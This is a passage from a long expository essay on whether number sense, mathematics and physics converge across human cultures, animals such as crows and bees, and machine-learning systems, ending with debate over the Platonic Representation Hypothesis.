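The Munduruku, another Amazonian people, have words for one to five but use most of them loosely, so the word for five can also describe seven or eight. Pierre Pica and colleagues tested 55 speakers in 2004. The speakers could tell which of two clouds of up to 80 dots was larger about as well as a French comparison group could. After watching two clouds of dots go into a can, they could also judge whether the total was more than a third cloud. But if six dots went in and four came out, they often couldn't say how many were left, and they did worse as the starting number rose. In a later test of geometry, Munduruku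 participants had to find the one drawing in each set of six that lacked a property the others shared, such as parallel lines. They were right 67% of the time, when guessing would have given 17%.

People without number words can still judge rough quantities, add them roughly and recognise basic geometry. Psychologists call the first ability the approximate number sense. It depends on ratios, so telling 40 dots from 80 is about as easy as telling 10 from 20, while 79 and 80 are too close to tell apart. Exact arithmetic with larger numbers seems to need a counting system, which people have to invent or learn, and people as capable as us can evidently live without one for a very long time.

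Some differences in counting are shallower. Japanese has different counting words for different shapes, but it also has general ones, so a Japanese speaker can easily count three long things and four flat things as seven things. The physicist Daniel Whiteson, interviewed on the podcast Mindscape, suggests a larger difference with his example of a Japanese speaker who sees three long things and four flat things where an English speaker sees seven things.

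### Place value and zero

In place-value notation, a digit's value depends on its position, so the 3 in 345 means three hundreds. Mesopotamian scribes used a base-60 system of this kind by about 2000 BCE. By the fourth century BCE, people in China were calculating with rods on counting boards, in effect using place value in base ten. The Maya counted days mostly in twenties. The base-ten digits most of the world now uses come from India.

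A place-value system needs a way to show that a place is empty. In base 60, a 1 followed by a 5 means 65, but with an empty place between them they mean 3,605. Mesopotamian scribes at first left a gap, which is easy to overlook, and by the third century BCE they were filling it with a special mark. The Maya drew a shell to mark an empty place. In India, zero also became a number in its own right. The mathematician Brahmagupta gave rules in 628 for adding, subtracting and multiplying with it, although he said that zero divided by zero is zero, which mathematicians no longer accept.

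The Maya provide the best evidence of independent discovery, because their ancestors had been separated from the peoples of Asia for more than ten thousand years before anyone wrote numbers down. India is a less clear case, because Greek astronomers adopted the Mesopotamian system, including a sign for the empty place, and Indian astronomers learned from the Greeks.

People who already write numbers by place therefore seem to converge on a zero sign. Place value itself is less clearly inevitable, since Egypt and Rome ran empires without it. The choice of base often reflects our ten fingers, or our twenty fingers and toes.

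### Proof and explanation

Greek and Chinese mathematicians reached many of the same results. *The Nine Chapters on the Mathematical Art*, a Chinese handbook compiled by about the first century CE, shows how to simplify 49/91 by repeatedly subtracting the smaller number from the larger. Taking 49 from 91 leaves 42, and taking 42 from 49 leaves 7. Since 7 goes into 42 exactly, it is the largest number that divides both 49 and 91, and the fraction is 7/13. Euclid gave the same procedure in his *Elements* around 300 BCE, and there is no good evidence that the Chinese learned it from him.

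The two books use the procedure differently. Euclid starts from definitions and basic assumptions and uses the procedure to prove general facts about numbers. He also proves that there are infinitely many primes. *The Nine Chapters* consists of 246 problems about topics such as fields, grain and taxes, with methods for solving them, and it never singles out prime numbers. But it gives a method, not found in Euclid, for solving several equations at once by setting them out in columns and subtracting one column from another. Europeans later named this method after Carl Friedrich Gauss.

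In 263 CE, the Chinese mathematician Liu Hui wrote a commentary on *The Nine Chapters* that explained why its methods work, often by cutting up a figure and rearranging the pieces. The historian Karine Chemla counts such explanations as proofs, meant to show that a procedure is correct. *Ancient Science of Mesopotamia, Egypt and China* is therefore unfair to him when it describes the knowledge of all three civilisations as unsystematic and says that theoretical understanding had to wait for Greek philosophy. However, Liu Hui didn't derive everything from a short list of assumptions. That style of mathematics seems to have begun only in Greece. Mathematicians everywhere now use it, but largely because they inherited it from Euclid rather than developing it independently.

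The study of inference has more than one origin. Aristotle classified valid arguments in Greece, and philosophers of the Nyaya school in India developed a standard form of their own. In their usual example, there is fire on the hill because there is smoke on the hill, and where there is smoke there is fire, as in a kitchen. The Nyaya philosophers included a familiar case like the kitchen because they were asking when a person is entitled to rely on the rule, while Aristotle didn't need one because he wanted forms of argument that hold for any subject.

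People also differ in how willing they are to reason from premises they can't check. In the early 1930s the psychologist Alexander Luria told unschooled farmers in Central Asia that all bears in the far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. When he asked what colour the bears in Novaya Zemlya were, many wouldn't say, because they had never been there. They may have been following a sensible rule of speaking only about what they knew, rather than reasoning badly. Maria Dias and colleagues found in 2005 that Brazilian adults with little schooling reasoned better from unfamiliar premises when the experimenter set the premises on another planet. People seem to have the ability to draw the inference already, but they differ in the habit of accepting a premise for the sake of argument, which mathematical proof relies on heavily.

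In *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?*, an excerpt from their 2025 book *Do Aliens Speak Physics?*, Whiteson and Warner look for the same mixture in the history of science. Some of their examples suggest convergence. Madhava's school in Kerala, in southern India, worked with infinite series centuries before Newton and Leibniz. It found that the infinite sum 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + … equals π/4, a result Leibniz rediscovered in the 1670s. People in many places also discovered fermentation independently, but without microscopes they couldn't know about yeast, and most of these societies credited a god. The technique converged because dough behaves the same way everywhere, while the explanations could differ because the bread rose whichever one people believed.

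Whiteson and Warner describe modern science as a combination of Indian, Islamic, Chinese and European traditions that trade and empire brought together. If they are right, modern science is a single example and can't show that separate civilisations would each arrive at it. The individual traditions are better evidence, but Skeptical Inquirer (2026) calls the record "mixed" on whether they began in the same direction. In *Aliens might not have the same physics as us*, Whiteson also warns that the fact that our laws of physics hold everywhere doesn't mean everyone must discover them. The second law of thermodynamics, for example, holds in galaxies a billion light years away whether or not anyone there has discovered it.

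Whiteson and Warner think the most important question is whether aliens would share our desire to understand nature, and they say we can't know until we meet some. They observe that even swordsmiths and bakers who learned by trial and error made up stories about why their methods worked, but this suggests only that the desire is common among humans.

### Number neurons in monkeys and crows

Animals also have an approximate number sense, and in some of them researchers can observe it in single brain cells. In 2002 Andreas Nieder and colleagues trained two macaques to look at a display of one to five dots, remember it for a second, and respond when a later display had the same number. About a third of the neurons they recorded in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, were sensitive to number. A neuron tuned to three fired fastest for three dots, more slowly for two or four, and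 slower still for one or five. The responses of neurons tuned to neighbouring numbers therefore overlap, which helps explain why those numbers are easy to confuse. Both the overlap and the confusion increase for larger numbers.

The last common ancestor of monkeys and crows lived more than 300 million years ago, and their brains are organised differently. The mammalian cortex has layers. According to the *NSF Workshop Report*, the corresponding part of a bird's brain consists of dense clusters of cells, though its sensory areas show some signs of layers and columns.

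Some neurons in crows respond most to a particular number of items, from one to four. *Format-dependent and format-independent representation of sequential and simultaneous numerosity* reports this from recordings of 376 neurons in two crows, in a brain area that handles complex tasks. The crows saw the items either together or one after another. In the paper's example neurons, the preferred number stayed the same when the researchers changed the timing of the items.

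Kirschhock and Nieder (2022), in *Number selective sensorimotor neurons in the crow translate perceived numerosity*, trained crows to peck as many times as a display indicated. They could predict from neural activity before the pecking whether a crow would peck too many or too few times, which suggests that crows use these signals to plan. Ditz, Kupferman and Nieder (2018), in *Neurons in the Hippocampus of Crows Lack Responses to Non-spatial Abstract Categories*, found that hardly any neurons in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory for places, respond to number, so number neurons aren't common throughout the brain.

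Months of training probably did not create the neurons, since Nieder's group has also found them in monkeys and crows that had never learned a number task. Similar units appear in artificial neural networks that nobody trained to count.

### What honeybees do with quantities

Honeybees are a harder test, because their ancestors separated from ours more than 600 million years ago and their brains have only about a million neurons. In an early navigation experiment in the 1990s, Lars Chittka and Karl Geiger trained bees to find food after passing a certain number of large landmarks, then changed the spacing. Most bees still flew the usual distance, but some stopped after the usual number of landmarks. *Counting insects* reports that several teams have since replicated the result, and that a laboratory version found an upper limit of four landmarks. *Number-Based Visual Generalisation in the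 Honeybee* (Gross, Pahl and colleagues, 2009) found a similar limit with pictures. Bees that had learned to match two shapes with two and three with three could also tell three from four without further training, but not four from five, or even four from six.

Scarlett Howard and her colleagues have made more ambitious claims about bees. RMIT's *Honeybees zero in on nothing* describes an experiment in which bees learned to choose whichever picture had fewer shapes. When Howard offered them a blank picture for the first time, they treated it as lower than one. In another experiment, bees saw shapes whose colour indicated whether to add one or subtract one, and they chose the right answer about two times in three.

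A picture with more shapes usually differs in other ways too, such as having more edge and a higher spatial frequency, a measure of how often light and dark alternate across the picture. In *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks* (2021), MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues trained ten bees to choose the picture with more shapes and ten to choose the one with fewer. With new shapes, the bees followed the rule 71% of the time. To separate number from the other cues, the researchers then paired three shapes with two shapes that had longer edges and a higher spatial frequency. Only 37% of choices followed number, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the bees had learned to choose by other visual features rather than by the number of shapes.

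MaBouDi and colleagues also built a model with nine artificial neurons, seven of which responded to spatial frequency. It passed the test on zero without representing number. A blank picture has no edges or alternation of light and dark, so it falls at the low end of the spatial frequency scale.

Zanon, Vallortigara and colleagues replied in *Stimuli that fit* (2026) that the critics had measured the pictures wrongly. Bees have blurry vision and rely heavily on coarse patterns, which the earlier analysis had left out. When the team included these patterns, spatial frequency no longer explained the bees' behaviour, and they concluded that the bees were processing number. An independent test is desirable because the team includes Howard and others whose experiments had been criticised, though that is no reason to reject the result.

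The reply weakens the objection about spatial frequency, but a new calculation alone doesn't explain why MaBouDi's bees preferred the wrong number when the cues conflicted. They may have used edge length instead. Still, an animal that prefers an easier cue may be able to use number when it has to, and differences between pictures can't easily explain how bees keep track of landmarks they pass one at a time. The evidence that bees have a sense of very small numbers is reasonably good, but the evidence for zero and arithmetic is weaker. *Quantitative abilities of invertebrates* also reports Samuel Shaki and Martin Fischer's separate argument that the arithmetic experiments needed harder tests on new problems.

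Scientists have a similar dispute over whether bees arrange numbers in space. *An insect brain organizes numbers on a left-to-right mental number line* presents evidence that they do. Bees trained on one number were then shown two identical pictures of another number, side by side. They went to the left picture if the new number was smaller and to the right one if it was larger. The paper treats this as further convergence between insects and vertebrates, but some scientists interviewed for Science News' *Honeybees order numbers from left to right, a study claims* thought it oversimplified complex human behaviour.

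Some of the bee researchers propose the honeybee as a model for intelligent aliens. They published their argument in the journal *Leonardo*, and Monash Lens summarises it in *Can we use bees as a model of intelligent alien life*. Humans and bees developed very different ways of communicating: humans use language, and bees use a waggle dance to show other bees where food is. If both can learn mathematics, then it might serve as a shared language for communicating with aliens. The researchers add that a creature able to add or subtract one could in theory represent every whole number.

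A bee that picks the picture with one more shape hasn't grasped that it could keep adding one forever, and matching experiments suggest that bees lose track at about four. Bees also learned these tasks from people who rewarded them with sugar water. In the World Economic Forum's *Scientists taught bees a simple number language* (2019), the researchers acknowledge that no species except humans has developed a language for numbers on its own. They had taught bees to link two symbols with two quantities, but didn't know whether the bees understood the symbols as quantities. A species with only a honeybee's number skills would probably not reply to a message made of prime numbers.

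### One branch of life

Even the rough number sense may not have evolved as independently as it appears. An essay in the journal Inference raises this problem for convergent evolution in general. Eyes and wings evolved several times, but always in eukaryotes, the branch of life whose cells have a nucleus. Hundreds of other lineages never produced them, so the eukaryotes may have inherited something early on that made eyes and wings possible. The repeated cases would then depend on one lucky event, which would make them weaker evidence that eyes and wings would evolve on other planets.

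The essay doesn't discuss number, but the argument applies even more strongly there, because the common ancestor of monkeys, crows and bees probably already had neurons. Crows and monkeys also inherited the same basic plan of the vertebrate brain. Networks of neurons may be good at producing a sense of number, and life elsewhere may have nothing like neurons.

One reply is that bacteria may lack a number sense because they have little use for one. An animal choosing between two fruit trees benefits from knowing which has more fruit, and anything that forages would face a similar choice. The Venus flytrap offers some support from outside the animal kingdom. It usually snaps shut only after an insect has touched its trigger hairs twice within about twenty seconds, and further touches cause it to make digestive enzymes. It has no neurons, and each touch seems to add to a chemical build-up inside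 the plant. But the flytrap, like animals, is a eukaryote, and counting touches is very different from comparing two quantities.

The essay also argues that human-like intelligence appeared only about 100,000 years ago, in a single species, and that this is strong evidence against expecting it elsewhere. One case can't establish that much, because the first species to develop such intelligence would be the only one at the time, however likely others were to follow. But exact arithmetic and proof are also known only in humans, so we have no second species to compare ourselves with.

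## Machines that learn without human examples

Every animal with a sense of number is related to us. Computer programs aren't, but people build them, and language models also learn from human writing. Some researchers do without that writing and give a program only the rules of a game, or a set of measurements, to see what it works out. If the program arrives at something people also discovered, it can't have copied it from human examples, though its designers' choices may still have led it there.

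### Go and chess

In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without seeing any human games. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the training. For each position, a neural network gave every move a probability and estimated who would win. The program then ran 1,600 quick simulations of how the game might continue, which usually led it to a stronger move than the network's first choice. Training adjusted the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the results of this search and its estimates of the winner closer to the actual outcomes. The program began with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. It then won all 100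 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

During training, AlphaGo Zero discovered much of what Go players know. Players have standard sequences for the corners of the board, called joseki, and the researchers list five that it found. After 47 hours, the corner sequence it played most often was one that professionals also play often. It later came to prefer a previously unknown variation.

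DeepMind (2017) said that AlphaGo Zero accumulated thousands of years of human knowledge of Go in a few days, but the program didn't learn in the same order as people. Beginners learn early about ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board. AlphaGo Zero mastered ladders surprisingly late. One likely reason is that each layer of its network combines information from neighbouring points, while the outcome of a ladder can depend on a stone in the opposite corner.

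Silver's team also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day, so playing like a person and playing well are evidently different skills.

The designers supplied the rules, a scoring method, the grid layout of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing. They also supplied Go itself, a game another civilisation might never invent. But anyone who adopted its rules and wanted to win would have a reason to find many of the same sequences of moves.

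Even a very strong Go program can lack an idea that people find easy. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a later Go program that also learned by playing itself. Their program won almost every game by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo didn't respond to the danger until it was too late. Most amateurs would have seen it, and human players have since used the same trick. KataGo's evaluations match those of experts in most ordinary positions, but it can't be judging whether a group is safe in quite the same way they do.

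*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that DeepMind also taught chess to a more general program, AlphaZero, by the same method. Researchers used probes to test whether human chess concepts had formed inside it. A probe is a simple formula that estimates some quantity, such as how safe a king is, from the activity inside a network. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) found that probes could recover many human concepts accurately, although nothing in the training had rewarded human-like play. Many of these concepts became detectable around the time AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing quickly.

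Probes can find only what researchers think to look for, and they can detect information that a network doesn't use. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues therefore searched AlphaZero without a list of human concepts. They showed that its games contain features missing from human games. They then extracted patterns from its internal activity, found chess positions that illustrated them, and gave these to four of the world's best grandmasters. After studying AlphaZero's moves, all four did better on similar positions. Four players are too few to determine how much of the improvement came from practice. But if the result holds up, people can learn chess concepts that centuries of human play had missed.

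Schut's team suggests that AlphaZero and human players also have slightly different goals. AlphaZero learned to evaluate each position assuming that both sides will play perfectly. A grandmaster plays against a person who gets tired and makes mistakes, so a position that is merely awkward for the opponent is worth having. Players who follow the same rules can therefore have reasons to notice different features of a position.

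### Number without counting lessons

Programs that play games are under pressure to find ideas that help them win, but a network can become sensitive to number without any such pressure. Andreas Nieder's group had found neurons in monkeys and crows that respond to particular numbers. In 2019 he and two colleagues showed pictures of up to 30 dots to a network that had learned only to sort photographs into a thousand categories. About a tenth of the units in its last layer each responded most strongly to a particular number, and the responses for neighbouring numbers overlapped much as they do in monkeys.

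In 2021 Gwangsu Kim, Se-Bum Paik and colleagues found similar units, which respond most to a particular number of dots, in a network that had not been trained to recognise objects or do anything else. Its connections still had their random starting strengths. The researchers proposed that some units become more active as dots are added and others become less active, and a unit that happens to receive input from both kinds can then respond most to a number in between.

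A rough sense of number may therefore be very easy for some networks to produce. However, engineers based the layered design of these networks partly on studies of the visual system of cats. Although the networks never saw a human count, their likeness to monkeys may still be partly copied through their design. They are weak evidence about minds that don't process images in this way.

### Nine plus five as two rotations

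On a 12-hour clock, nine plus five is two. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a small network they had trained to add on a clock with 113 hours. They showed it 30% of the possible sums with their answers, and it had to work out the rest. They gave it each number as an arbitrary label, so nothing in the input indicated that 6 comes after 5. The network first memorised its examples and only much later got new sums right.

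To add 5 hours to 9 o'clock, a child would probably count on from nine. The network had instead arranged the numbers around circles and was adding them by rotation. On an ordinary clock, each hour is a turn of 30°, so 9 is a turn of 270° and 5 is a turn of 150°. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the position of 2.

Inside the network, each number is a pair of coordinates, the cosine and the sine of its angle. These are (0, −1) for 9 and (−0.87, 0.5) for 5. Two rules from trigonometry combine them:

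- cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b, which gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5.
- sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b, which gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87.

The result, (0.5, 0.87), is the cosine and sine of 60°. The network then scores every hour by how closely its angle matches this one. The right answer, 2 o'clock, scores 1, but 1 o'clock and 3 o'clock both score 0.87, so a small error could easily produce the wrong hour. Repeating the calculation with a different size of turn per hour fixes this. If each hour is a turn of 150°, 1 o'clock and 3 o'clock score −0.87. Adding the two sets of scores gives 2 o'clock a total of 2, and no other hour gets more than 1. According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), earlier studies all found that networks learn several separate circuits of this kind, each with its own size of turn.

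Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described another method in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). They called the previous method the "clock" and the new one the "pizza", because the new one uses the inside of the circle as well as the edge. A pizza network takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a clock face, the point halfway between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, and doubling that angle gives 14 hours, or 2 o'clock.

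The halfway point is closer to the centre when the two numbers are further apart. For 10 and 4, which are opposite each other, it is at the centre and has no direction. The networks in these studies avoid that problem because their clocks have an odd number of hours, such as 59, so no two hours are exactly opposite. But a pizza circuit still gives weaker answers for numbers that are nearly opposite. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) reports that the scores are proportional to the cosine of half the angle between the two numbers, ignoring any minus sign. Scores in a clock circuit don't depend on that angle, so researchers can use this difference to tell the two methods apart.

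Which method a network uses depends partly on its components. The clock method has to multiply its inputs, while the pizza method needs only operations like dropping a minus sign, which standard networks do easily. Zhong's team found the pizza method in small networks designed to give each input a weight fixed in advance.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks are both versions of one more abstract algorithm, related to the Chinese remainder theorem. On a 12-hour clock, the theorem lets us identify an hour from two remainders. An hour that leaves 2 when divided by 3 must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. If it also leaves 2 when divided by 4, it must be 2, 6 or 10, and only 2 is in both lists. A 59-hour clock can't be divided evenly like this, but an approximate version works. In one pizza network, a neuron that responds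 strongly to a number also responds strongly to the numbers four before and four after it. Several groups of neurons, each with a different spacing, together narrow the possibilities to one answer.

Both sides seem to be right about what they measured, but they disagree about how much detail to include when deciding whether two methods are the same. The circles appear in both kinds of network, presumably because the task is circular, while the finer details vary with the parts each network has available. Mathematicians have used the same idea since Joseph Fourier's work on heat in the early nineteenth century. So the networks did arrive at human mathematics, though not the method children learn for adding hours.

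The researchers chose a task in which each sum had exactly one right answer. Nanda's team also penalised large connection strengths during training, and found that the network needed some pressure of this kind to move beyond memorising. This gives some support to Minsky's economics principle, since the general method appeared when the penalty put memorising at a disadvantage.

### Rediscovering the laws of motion

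In physics, unlike in a game or a sum, nobody tells the physicist which quantities matter. Early programs avoided this difficulty. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson had a program search through mathematical formulas for quantities that stay constant as an object moves. According to *Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2019), the program recovered standard energy formulas for several real systems. But the researchers had already chosen which quantities it would track, such as the angle of a pendulum and how fast that angle was changing.

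Lipson and others at Columbia University later removed that help by giving a system only video (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021, *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*). Each frame contained 49,152 numbers, although two are enough to describe a swinging pendulum. One network learned to predict the next frames, and the team estimated how many independent quantities its internal activity contained. A second network then compressed this activity into that many variables. The system correctly found four variables for a double pendulum, which has a second arm hanging from the first, and six when one arm was elastic.

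For the double pendulum, the researchers could roughly match two of the four variables to the angles of the arms, but they couldn't identify the other two. According to Columbia Engineering, the system found the same number of variables each time the team restarted it, but the variables were different. Lipson had wondered whether intelligent aliens would discover our laws of physics or describe the universe in another way. He thinks some phenomena may look mysterious only because we are using the wrong variables.

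This disagrees with human physics less than it may seem to. Chen and colleagues trained another small network to translate the machine's variables into ordinary ones, and it could recover the double pendulum's angles to within about ten degrees. The unfamiliar variables therefore contained much of the same information. A town's location can likewise be given as latitude and longitude or as distance and direction from London. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) also notes that even simple systems have more than one possible set of variables. The machine's count of variables relied partly on an idea from human mechanics. Because positions and velocities come in pairs, the team rounded each estimate to the nearest even number.

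A network can also predict motion without finding the laws behind it. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse. Isaac Newton later explained both these orbits and falling objects by a single force that weakens with the square of the distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learned to predict orbits could also discover Newton's law of force. They trained one on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions for new systems were almost perfect.

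If the network had worked out Newton's mechanics, it should have been able to learn about forces from a few examples. Vafa's team gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and had a program look for a formula that fitted its answers. Five samples produced five different laws, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. The program recovered the right law from a model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the program didn't cause the failure.

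The team found something similar with Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's pieces. A network that predicted legal moves nearly perfectly often made mistakes when reconstructing the board, but its mistaken boards frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. It had learned little about the board beyond what it needed to predict legal moves.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the original design. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each an arbitrary label, so the network had to learn which intervals were close together. It learned this so badly that a circular orbit became a blur in its internal map. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added small errors to the training data so that the network would learn to recover from its own mistakes.

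Even then, the network didn't find Newton's force. When it was given the last 100 positions, probes recovered the shape of the ellipse from its activity almost perfectly, and the force less well. When it was given only the last two, probes recovered the force better than the ellipse. Two positions show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, which is enough to calculate the next position from Newton's law but far too little to draw an ellipse. The network with the longer memory made better predictions, because fitting a curve to many points evens out small errors.

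Liu's team regards the Newtonian network as the one of the two that learned real physics, since Newton's law should also work in situations the network has never seen. That view is reasonable, but the experiments gave no advantage to a network that learned Newton's law. Both teams left out the planets' pull on each other, so ellipses were exactly right in their simulated worlds. An alien astronomer with long records of one very regular planet might never need the idea of force.

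A narrow theory should be less likely to fit a wider range of problems. In *AI-Newton*, Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025) gave a program positions and times from 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs, slopes and planets, but no concept of mass, force or energy. The program defined mass by hanging a ball from a spring and measuring how far the spring stretched. It also found that a quantity we call kinetic energy stays constant when balls collide but not when a spring pushes them. To extend the rule to springs, it added a term we call elastic potential energy. It went on to find the conservation of energy, Newton's second law and the law of gravitation, though some of its formulas differed from ours by a factor of two. The order of discovery varied between runs.

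Fang and colleagues describe the program as having no prior knowledge of physics, which is true only in a narrow sense. They had already divided the world into balls, springs and slopes. They also told it to treat constant quantities as important and to repair a failed law by adding simple terms. These are habits of human physicists, and they are probably a large part of why the program arrived at human physics.

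Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, gave their networks more freedom. Each network learned a separate formula for every system and one shared rule for calculating motion from those formulas. It could build the rule from 172 possible terms, and the possible rules included those of two standard theories from human physics. The Hamiltonian approach starts from kinetic plus potential energy, and the Lagrangian approach usually starts from kinetic minus potential energy.

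When the networks learned from only a spring or a pendulum, more than 90% of them arrived at something like the Hamiltonian theory. As the team added harder systems, most moved towards the Lagrangian theory and used fewer terms, because a rule that happens to work for a spring often fails for a planet. Fu and colleagues suggest that the Lagrangian theory is the only correct one among those available. But they also point out that it works directly with the kind of coordinates they had supplied, while the Hamiltonian theory needs momentum in a particular form. With different data, the networks might well have favoured the Hamiltonian theory. Physicists use both, and for ordinary mechanical systems they make the same predictions.

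Machines that learn without human examples tend to reach human answers when the task allows only one, as with a sum or the next position of a planet. They have less reason to share our concepts, although having more to explain seems to narrow the choice of concepts. An alien physicist who studied as many kinds of motion as we do would probably predict the same orbits, but might not have the concept of force. Human physicists can calculate motion without it too, because the Lagrangian method can be carried out entirely with energies.

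## Whether separately trained networks form the same representations

The networks that learned to add or to predict orbits were small, and each had a single task. Researchers can also compare the internal representations of much larger networks trained on huge collections of photographs or text, even when one network was trained only on pictures and another only on text. If such different networks organise the world in the same way, that looks like convergence, which some researchers attribute to the world itself.

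### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

A network's representation of a picture or sentence is the pattern of activity that the input produces in its units. Unit 17 in one network has no particular connection with unit 17 in another, so comparing them directly makes little sense. Researchers instead compare which inputs each network represents in similar ways. For example, if a photo of a bridge produces almost the same activity in one network as a photo of a viaduct, and very different activity from a photo of a cat, they check whether the same is true in another network.

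*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the representations in separately trained networks become more alike as the networks improve, because the networks are approaching one shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the networks supposedly infer the real things behind them.

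Huh's team gives several reasons to expect separately trained networks to form similar representations. There are fewer ways to do many tasks well than to do one well, so networks that do many things can differ less. Larger networks are also more likely to be able to form the best representation, if there is one. Finally, networks tend to settle on simple solutions, much as Minsky thought minds would when they search.

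The team also proves a version of the hypothesis for an idealised world. Suppose a network is trained to predict whether two things happened close together. It does best if the similarity between its representations of them reflects how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. For example, if lightning and thunder each occur in one moment out of 100, they would coincide by chance in one moment out of 10,000. If they actually coincide in one moment out of 200, which is 50 times as often, the similarity should be the logarithm of 50, plus or minus a constant. A network trained on a picture of every event and a network trained on a sentence about every event will learn the same ratio, as long as each event has its own picture and its own sentence. Real pictures and sentences don't correspond this neatly. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of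 speech", which is hard to convey in a picture.

### Counting shared neighbours

To test the hypothesis on real networks, Huh's team gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision networks and the pictures' captions to language models. In each vision network, they found every picture's ten nearest neighbours, the other pictures with the most similar representations. They did the same for the captions in each language model. If four of a picture's ten neighbours have captions that are among the ten neighbours of its own caption, the overlap for that picture is 0.4. The score for a pair of networks is the average overlap across all the pictures.

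Unrelated networks would also sometimes share a nearest neighbour. Each item has 1,023 possible neighbours, so each of its ten nearest in the first network has a 10 in 1,023 chance of being among its ten nearest in the second. The overlap expected by chance is therefore about 0.01.

Better language models overlapped more with the vision networks, but the highest score was only about 0.16, meaning that fewer than two neighbours in ten agreed on average. That is far above chance but far from complete agreement. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference. They also compared 78 vision networks with one another, and those that succeeded at more tasks had more similar representations.

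The score depends heavily on how many items the researchers use. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues measured how much each item's ten nearest neighbours overlapped between vision networks and language models. The median overlap fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. Koepke and colleagues had reported a similar drop and concluded that the networks share only a coarse structure. In a small collection, a bridge's nearest neighbours might include any large outdoor structure, while in a large one they might all be stone bridges over rivers, so a match requires much finer distinctions. But the overlap expected by chance also falls, from about 0.04 to 0.0006. The overlap in Shi's test therefore rose from a little over twice the chance level to about 14 times it, so the fall in the raw score makes the agreement look weaker than it is.

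### Correcting for chance

Larger networks may also score higher for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. First, even unrelated networks score above zero on global measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items and equals 1 for a perfect match. This baseline rises with the number of units in a layer. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so networks with more layers get more chances at a high score.

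To correct for both, Gröger's team shuffled the captions so they no longer matched their pictures, then repeated the procedure, including the search for the best layers. They counted a real score as zero unless it exceeded a level that shuffled captions rarely reach, and rescaled the rest so that a perfect match was 1. If that level is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

After the correction, CKA's correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while neighbour overlap's stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which items are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are. They named this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They acknowledge that similarity has no true scale to check a score against, so although they found little evidence for global convergence, they haven't shown that it doesn't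 happen.

Shi and colleagues replied that the correction itself may have removed the trend. The chance level of CKA differs between layers, and the correction subtracts roughly the highest chance level anywhere in the two networks. If that level grows faster with network size than the real score, a rising trend can turn into a falling one. On a scale from −1 (a steady fall) to 1 (a steady rise), the correction changed the CKA trend from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family of language models, but hardly changed it in the Pythia family. When the team compared networks at a fixed depth instead of searching for the best layers, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families they studied. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

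Their evidence has weak points too. The LLaMA-1 result comes from only three model sizes. Three values can fall in only six orders, so chance could easily produce a steady rise or fall. Shi's team also found that the results depend on how researchers prepare the data. Huh's team had trimmed extreme activity values before comparing networks. In one model family, skipping this step reversed the trend in both CKA and neighbour overlap, which is a problem for all sides of the dispute.

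You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, suspected that Gröger's comparison had mixed up two questions, whether agreement is local or global and whether it concerns links or distances. For each network, they found the shortest set of links that connects all the items, like the shortest set of roads joining every town. After Gröger's correction, better networks still shared more of these links, but the trend faded as the team required the lengths to match more closely. The team concluded that networks converge on a global structure of links. However, Shi's team found that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure largely repeats the local one.

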